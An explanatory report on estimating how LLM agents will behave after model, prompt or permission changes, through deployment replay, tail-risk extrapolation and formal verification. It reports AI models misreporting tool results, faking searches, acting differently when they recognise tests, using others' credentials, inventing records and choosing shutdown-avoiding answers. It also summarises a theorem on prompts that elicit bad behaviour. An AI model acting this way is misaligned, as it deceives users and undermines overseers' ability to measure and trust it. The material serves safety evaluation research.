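The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on software that uses AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them that includes the results they must achieve, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

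The plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain the program on images from new scanners, provided it still detects at least a stated share of strokes on a fixed test set. The plan could not add tumour diagnosis, because that would be a new intended use.

A plan of this kind works best when the manufacturer controls every change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a product built on another company's language model can change its behaviour when that company releases a new version, even if the product's own code hasn't changed. Zhou also finds that regulators' guidance describes what companies must demonstrate but not how to test it. Such a plan can also require many test cases, about 2,100 if each update must stay within two percentage points of the old version's accuracy and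 one case in ten flips between correct and incorrect.

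## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur after release

A test suite can show that a new prompt does worse than the old one, but it usually can't show how often customers will run into the problem, because developers deliberately fill test suites with hard cases. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on its set of difficult conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". If the shop's manager tolerates one disclosure of personal details in 10,000 replies, they can't tell from a 4% failure rate on hard cases whether the agent will stay within that limit.

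*Replay* estimates the rate itself. Developers give recorded real conversations to the changed system and count how often the behaviour occurs in its replies.

### How replay works

OpenAI described its version of replay in June 2026. Let X be the model that the company wants to release and Y the one that people are using now. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the process into five steps:

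1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions of a grader, which is another model, and the grader labels every new reply. The share of replies with the label is the forecast, which they then freeze.
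5. After release, the same grader labels X's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the draw is random, the sample has about the same mix of common and unusual requests as real use, so the researchers can estimate the behaviour's rate by dividing its count by the sample size. Freezing the forecast stops them from adjusting it once they know the answer.

The shop's manager could test the line "Keep replies under 100 words" the same way, by running the agent with that line on recorded customer messages and counting the replies that leave out a return address the customer needs.

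### Forecasts for twenty behaviours

Williams and colleagues tried replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which cover four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, while the team froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Six of the 20 behaviours show the range of results (cases per 100,000 replies):

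| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search.

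OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. If a behaviour actually occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

Replay was also better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The older tests consist of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the behaviours that both methods cover, the rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 and the older tests in seven. This comparison slightly favours replay, because nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. In three of the older tests' six misses, both models had a perfect score, so the tests predicted no direction.

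A much cruder forecast, that every rate will stay the same, is harder to beat. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and had no significant advantage overall (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is already a good forecast, and replay adds errors of its own.

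The harassment figures show one such error. When the team replayed GPT-5.2, they found 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies, although the real rate was 56.0. The replay of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is about a third lower than GPT-5.2's real rate but almost the same as its replayed rate. The comparison between replays was closer to the actual change, a rise of 13%. Developers can therefore cancel part of the error by replaying both versions, which is how the team predicted whether rates would rise or fall.

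The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the replay system and registered a second set after release, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes that had favoured replay. After the corrections, replay's rate estimates beat those from the older tests for 6 of 9 behaviours instead of 8, and the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

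### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The forecast was for a steep fall from the GPT-5.2 rate, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations both matched, any remaining gap, apart from sampling noise, came from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main fault was that the replays generated replies with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed.

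This kind of error is especially likely when a configuration change works through code. Sending a stored conversation directly to the model would have missed the Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning, because the replay would never have run the faulty code.

Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that drift may come from system prompt edits, whose effects the team could not separate from other causes. They concluded that the most recent conversations are probably a better basis for estimates than conversations from a long period.

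Replay can also reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated auditor found it when run afterwards on simulated conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is the only new misbehaviour the company knows of in those releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the auditor finds rarer ones.

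### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder for an agent, because each step depends on what its tools return. If the shop replayed old conversations with the real payment system connected, the agent would refund customers a second time. If the shop used only the recorded results, it would have no result to return when the changed agent looked up an order that the old agent had not.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model make up the tool results. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four aids:

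- the tool results from the original session
- a copy of the code project as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The simulator was tested on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from a judge that could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real ones.

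This evidence is weaker than the evidence for chat. Only one kind of judge compared the sessions, and the team had tuned the simulator's instructions against it over eight rounds. They also used only sessions for which they had the complete code. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but did not compare them with the actual rates after release.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast from tests also goes wrong if the model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues measured how often this might happen with GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model to label each conversation as real use or a test. They also had a monitor check the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people graded or supervised it.

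| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about grading or supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for covert pursuit of unintended goals | 100% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (fixing bugs) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations lack most of these cues because real people wrote them.

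Recognising a test can make a model look better than it is. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group. Models took more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks.

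Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones.

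Success depended heavily on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. If test scores can be either too high or too low, developers cannot correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

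Such a test can still rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that the models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

Models are recognising tests more often as they improve. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts.

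Replay reduces the problem but does not remove it. OpenAI says in its December account that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial. The figures in the table are for a model that is now about a year old and mostly cover chat, so they are poor evidence that a current agent would mistake a replayed session for a real one.

### What zero cases can prove

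OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a behaviour has rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Zero cases in *n* replies therefore leave a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. For 200,000 replies, the bound is 1.5 cases per 100,000. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could have a spotless replay of that size and still produce up to 1,500 cases a day.

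A behaviour that occurs at a rate of one in 200,000 replies would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000, but about 37% of such samples would contain no cases. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same calculation to 100,000 conversations, where a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

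To confirm a limit of one disclosure in 10,000 replies, the shop would need 30,000 replayed replies with no disclosures. At 20,000 replies a month, that is six weeks of records. The bound also holds only if the grader detects every case. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could include more of the risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose 1% of the shop's messages ask about somebody else's order, and disclosures happen only in reply to those. If the agent answers 3,000 such messages without a disclosure, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 0.1% for that group and one in 100,000 for all replies. A random sample would need 300,000 messages to give the same overall bound. But the calculation misses any disclosures in kinds of conversation that the manager considered harmless.

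Developers can also search for rare failures. OpenAI runs agents that repeatedly change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the agents look for situations that cause it instead of sampling real ones.

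### Extrapolating from near misses

Each message has some probability of producing a given behaviour. A message that gets a harmless reply may still have a one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the message's *elicitation probability*, and uses the highest values in a small sample of messages to predict the highest value among many more.

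They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of messages that score above ψ. For many behaviours, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative, since fewer messages reach higher scores. The riskiest of *n* messages should have a score that about one message in *n* exceeds. Setting S to 1/*n* gives the forecast

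Q(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

and reversing the conversion gives the probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of drawing out a customer's address, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The line through these points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 messages and about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000, which is twenty times the highest chance in the test.

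Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

One experiment resembles a configuration change. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, each for an assistant with a different job and personality, and the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. From a sample of the prompts, the researchers forecast the highest probability of such an answer under any of the remaining prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the unwanted answer more likely than the alternative. A company whose customers write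 their own system prompts could use such a forecast to estimate the highest probability of unwanted behaviour under any of those prompts. But the questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

The extrapolation needs each message's elicitation probability, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by resending the message takes tens of thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that such low probabilities are common. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to trick them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, it gave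 at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To measure these probabilities cheaply, Angell and colleagues make a deliberately less safe copy of the model. They add a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which they get by comparing the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. The copy gives harmful replies often, and they correct for this with a weight:

P(harm) ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

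Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are replies from the copy, and *h* is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The reply has probability *p* under the original model and *q* under the copy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies from the copy are harmful, and each of those is 3,000 times less likely under the original model than under the copy. The estimate is then (300 × 1/3,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The original model might have given no harmful replies in 1,000 tries.

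The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a commercial model's developer can use it but customers who rent the model cannot.

Angell and colleagues showed how much the wording of a request can matter. They had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely give a harmful answer when other customers ask the same thing in different words.

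### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation did worse on real messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to user messages labelled toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was about 60 times too low.

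The forecast may be wrong for several reasons. The line may curve beyond the range of the sample. The sample may also lack a rare, more dangerous kind of message. If one in 5,000 of the shop's messages comes from a practised fraudster, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The line then describes only ordinary customers, but about 20 of every 100,000 messages after release will come from fraudsters. Finally, people may send different messages after release.

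The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights, and the messages came from one collection. But the errors all underestimated the risk, so developers should not treat such a forecast as an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line, but retraining is not a configuration change.

### From new models to new prompts and permissions

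Williams and colleagues studied new models, so applying their results to a prompt edit is an inference. The procedure stays the same, with the new prompt in place of the new model. Some things should be easier because the old configuration is still available. Developers can run both versions through the same replay system, and faults in that system will affect both.

The effects of small edits are probably also harder to predict, because many will change rates by less than 1.5-fold, and in that range replay did worse than assuming no change. Chance also hides small effects on rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a replay of 200,000 should find about 20 cases, but the 95% interval for a count of 20 is about 12 to 31. An edit that raised the true rate by half would raise the expected count to 30, which is still inside that interval, so its effect would be hard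 to distinguish from chance.

Replay also stops after one reply, so it won't show whether shorter answers lead customers to ask more follow-up questions. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were not testing edits meant to change the length or style of replies.

If a permission edit leaves the model's tool list unchanged, it affects only the conversations in which the permission gate decides a call differently. A program can find these by applying the old and new rules to every recorded call. Suppose the refund limit rises from $200 to $300, and 40 of 20,000 recorded conversations contain a refund request between those amounts. The edit should then affect about 0.2% of conversations, and the manager needs to replay only those 40. This estimate is based on how a gate works, not on an experiment,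 and it holds only while customers keep asking for the same things.

### When users ask for different things

A new tool changes what users ask for. OpenAI warns that past conversations may be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit. Replaying old conversations can show whether the agent offers credit to customers who wanted refunds, but few of those conversations contain a request for store credit, because the agent could not issue it.

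The overall rate of a behaviour is the average of its rates for each kind of request, weighted by each kind's share of conversations. Suppose the agent misstates the shop's terms in 10% of conversations about store credit and 0.5% of all others. If 1% of the recorded conversations are about store credit, replaying them gives a forecast of about 0.6% overall. If that share rises to 15% after launch, the real rate will be about 1.9%, even though the forecast for each kind of request was right. A manager who expects such a shift can replay each kind of request separately, calculate the overall rate for several possible shares, and then replace those with real shares from the first days of a gradual release.

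Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people used much older ChatGPT models, and compared the results with recent rates in ChatGPT. In Williams and colleagues' version of this comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate when it answered the old messages, so old requests can sometimes expose the misuse of a tool that the earlier system didn't have.

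Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data contain little that resembles a long task with tools. A shop that turns a chatbot into an agent has a similar problem, because its records contain what customers asked a system that could only talk.

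OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model that could work on a task for a long time, and it failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before it let a limited group use the model again. Both the model and the kind of work were new, so the case doesn't show what a new tool alone would do.

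Some users will also deliberately adapt to the change. After the refund limit rises to $300, fraudsters may ask for $299 more often than they did in conversations recorded under the old limit. The permission policy still caps each refund, but the manager can learn how many such requests arrive only by counting them after the change.

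## Proofs about the model itself, and arguments that prediction is impossible

Replaying conversations gives the shop's manager an estimate of how often the agent will leave out a return address. A proof that an edit makes no difference would be more useful. Language models are neural networks, and researchers have proved properties of other neural networks, but only simple properties of small networks. Some people argue that nobody could ever prove such things about a general-purpose AI system.

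### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. Proof tools work best when that function is *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero.

A test tries one input at a time. A proof tool starts with a whole region of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how low and how high each value can go. Suppose *a* and *b* can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and a tiny network computes

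output = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs.

The bounds are wider than necessary because the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at once. The output is the distance between *a* and *b*, which never exceeds 1. If someone wanted to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, the tool would report a possible violation, even though none can occur.

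Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard remedy in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. The tool runs the network on the suspected violation to check whether it is real. If it is a false alarm, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. When *a* is at least *b*, the second ReLU is zero and the output lies between 0 and 1. When *b* is larger, the first ReLU is zero and the same bounds hold, so the output never exceeds 1. A network with 300 ReLUs could need up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, so tools first try the split they estimate will tighten the bounds most.

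### Comparing two networks

Developers often *prune* a trained network, removing weights to make it smaller, and want to know whether it still behaves like the original. One way to state this is that the two networks' outputs differ by less than some small number ε for every input in a region.

Bounding each network's output separately gives a loose bound on how much the two outputs differ. Suppose the old network computes ReLU(*x*) and the new one ReLU(1.01*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1. The old output lies between 0 and 1 and the new one between 0 and 1.01. From those bounds alone, the new output could be as much as 1 lower or 1.01 higher than the old.

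A joint analysis tracks the difference between the two models through the layers. Before the ReLU, the two values differ by 0.01*x*, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the difference stays within those limits. Considering negative and positive *x* separately narrows the range to between 0 and 0.01, because both outputs are zero when *x* is negative and the new one is higher by 0.01*x* when *x* is positive.

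| Method | New output minus old output |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately | −1 to 1.01 |
| Follow the difference | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Follow the difference and split at *x* = 0 | 0 to 0.01 |

The advantage is clearest when the two networks are identical. *ReluDiff* (2020), which introduced a tool for comparing networks this way, reports that two leading tools for single networks had difficulty proving that identical networks were the same, while ReluDiff could do it in less than a second. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such a case, in which the difference starts at zero and stays zero in every layer.

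Later tools tightened the bounds. *NeuroDiff* (2020) approximates the effect of ReLU on the difference more closely. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, which also records how each value depends on the original inputs, so it does not treat related values as independent. On pruned networks that sort particle collisions for the physics laboratory CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose tool.

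Joint analysis helps less with proving that both networks choose the same label, which is usually what users of a classifier care about. Suppose the old network scores "cat" at 5.00 and "dog" at 4.99. A change of 0.01 in each score can reverse the choice, and any large region contains inputs with scores this close. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks gave no advantage in proving that their labels match, and argue that this is a basic limit of the approach. They propose a weaker requirement that takes the network's confidence into account, which tools can prove over much larger regions. They also proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete. A disagreement is quick to confirm once found, but every known method of proving that there is none takes exponential time on some networks.

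These comparisons all run two networks on the same input, whereas a prompt edit changes the input and keeps the network the same. The closest research is on *global robustness*, which requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other give outputs within δ. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, proves this by tracking the difference between two runs of one network and splitting cases by whether that difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems, it solved more than tools that split on individual values.

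The networks in these tests are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of weights. Fukuda and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Their other test networks classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Language models also use attention, which multiplies values that both depend on the input and is harder to bound than ReLU.

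For larger problems, researchers have accepted weaker guarantees. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can prove properties of a network whose weights vary within stated limits. When an exact analysis is intractable, the tool gives bounds that hold with a stated probability. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original. These probabilistic guarantees are closer to the rates estimated from a replay than to a solver's proof about a refund rule.

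Exact proofs about large models exist, but they concern a different question. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs meant to run the same model perform the same computation. Such a check might catch faults like the one OpenAI suspected in its replays, which generated replies with different software from the product's, but it doesn't show what the replies will contain.

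### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Another approach is to find out how a particular model works and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

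Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. Suppose a researcher finds that the model's attention picks out the largest number and that the rest of the model copies it. The researcher can then check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, that attention favours the larger one by a wide enough margin. If it does for every pair, it also picks out the largest number in every list, so nobody has to run the model on all the lists. This example is simplified, but such a proof does take less computation than running every list, and the difference grows quickly with the length of the list.

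*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation makes it lower, often so low that it is useless. The bound therefore also measures how good the explanation is.

The experiments covered only transformers with a single attention layer and without several components that real language models have. The main obstacle was that the proof has to assume the worst wherever the explanation is only approximate, and even small errors add up across steps to a weak bound. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead.

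### What a proof about a prompt edit would have to say

Suppose the manager wants a proof that "Keep replies under 100 words" is harmless. Let *p* be the old system prompt and *p*′ the new one, and let B(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if the reply *y* to conversation *x* leaves out a return address that the customer needs. The claim would be something like

P(B(*x*, *y*) = 1 | *p*′, *x*) ≤ P(B(*x*, *y*) = 1 | *p*, *x*) + δ for every *x* in X

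where X is a set of conversations and δ is the largest increase the manager will accept.

Someone has to decide when a customer "needs" an address, and if a second model does this, the proof has to cover that model too.

The proof must also cover whole replies, because a tight bound on each token gives little guarantee about the reply. Suppose a tool could show that the edit never shifts the model's next-token probabilities by more than 1% in total, whatever the text so far. Two 100-token replies, one under each prompt, could still differ with a probability of up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

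X, the region of inputs, is the hardest part to define. In image recognition, a region has a natural meaning, because people agree that a photograph still shows the same thing when its pixels become slightly lighter or darker. Text has no such regions, partly because a language model first converts each token to a list of numbers, and almost all the points near the numbers for "refund" correspond to no token. Two prompts with the same meaning, such as "Keep replies short" and "Please answer briefly", may not share a word, while adding "not" to an instruction reverses it. Prompt edits also change the number of tokens, so the old and new inputs differ in length.

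The manager would like X to be "messages from customers who want to return something", but no limits on the numbers define that set. A region large enough to contain all such messages would also contain a vast number of inputs that no text could produce, and the claim would probably be false for some of them. The tool might return one of these as a counterexample, and the manager would learn nothing from it. The alternative is to list the messages and check them one by one, which is testing.

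In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, points out that verification tools often treat a computer's numbers as exact. Computers round, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a long calculation, such errors can change which token scores highest. The speaker argues that conclusions about exact numbers are therefore irrelevant to the real model, and that even a small model of a few billion weights is far beyond what current tools can usefully verify.

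### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some people argue that size is a side issue because prediction is impossible in principle. They rely on a 1953 result by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. He proved that for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "it will at some point issue a $1,000 refund", no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

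The proof starts with any program Q that never issues refunds and builds a new program that runs Q and then issues a $1,000 refund. The new program issues the refund exactly when Q finishes. A procedure that could always predict the refund could therefore always predict whether Q finishes, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that for every Q.

The argument about AI then runs as follows:

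1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing.
2. A deployed AI system is a program.
3. Therefore no procedure can decide whether a deployed AI system will ever do a given thing.

The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A procedure that fails on some programs may work perfectly on the ones people care about. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that a solver can always compare two policies, and Tether's invariants hold for traces of any length. A developer can also release only systems for which a proof exists, though this means rejecting some harmless ones.

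The theorem's difficulty doesn't apply to a language model on its own, because the model's weights are fixed, it does a fixed amount of work for each token, and it accepts a limited amount of text. A model with 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. This number is finite, so a program could in principle run the model on every input and record the probability of every reply.

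No program will ever check every input in practice. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each were a computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10¹¹⁶. A shortcut might exist for a particular model, as it does for the transformers that pick the largest number, but nobody has found one for a large language model.

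The theorem applies more strongly to agents. An agent that can read and write files of any size and work for any number of steps can act as a Turing machine, with the files as its tape, if its model can reliably follow a written table of rules. Whether such an agent will ever issue a refund is undecidable in general, for much the same reason that permission leaks are undecidable in Harrison and colleagues' system. Limiting storage and the number of steps makes the question decidable, but there are far too many cases to check them all.

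The theorem rules out a universal method for predicting what the agent will try to do. This limit is less serious than it sounds for a developer who controls what surrounds the agent, because a proof that a gate blocks large refunds does not depend on how the agent behaves.

### A theorem about prompting bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt can still elicit it. If they are right, no wording in a system prompt can rule such behaviour out.

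They treat the model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has written a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

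- α is greater than zero.
- The bad source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence from the bad source is more likely under that source than under the good one, by a factor whose logarithm is at least β.

A prompt then acts as evidence about which source is producing the text. If an attacker writes sentences typical of the bad source, each one multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models, and the low ends of their ranges are log(1/α) = 18 and β = 5. At those values, the bad source starts at odds of about 1 to 66 million, and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After four sentences they are roughly 7 to 1 in its favour.

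According to the theorem, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With the same figures and ε = 0.1, this comes to 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Further training helps little because α appears inside a logarithm. Making the bad source a million times rarer would raise the number of sentences needed by only about three.

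The paper's results on protective system prompts are the most relevant to configuration changes. Under some further assumptions, a protective prompt lengthens the attack that the theorem guarantees will work, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, but never makes an attack impossible. If the developer samples many replies and sends only the best one, the length of the guaranteed attack grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

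Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences to prompt the ordinary version. The ordinary model also became disagreeable after a few sentences, in line with the theory. Adding the default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

There are good objections to the theorem. Its proof requires much more than the condition Wolf and colleagues give in their summary, that a behaviour has a probability above zero, which practically every possible reply from a language model meets. The bad source must also stay bad after every possible text and keep producing evidence of its badness for as long as the attack lasts. If it sometimes drifted back to good behaviour, the evidence might never build up far enough. Wolf and colleagues call the blend one possible way to model a language model. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model,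 so they had to use a separately trained copy as a stand-in. Llama 2 is also a 2023 model, far behind today's.

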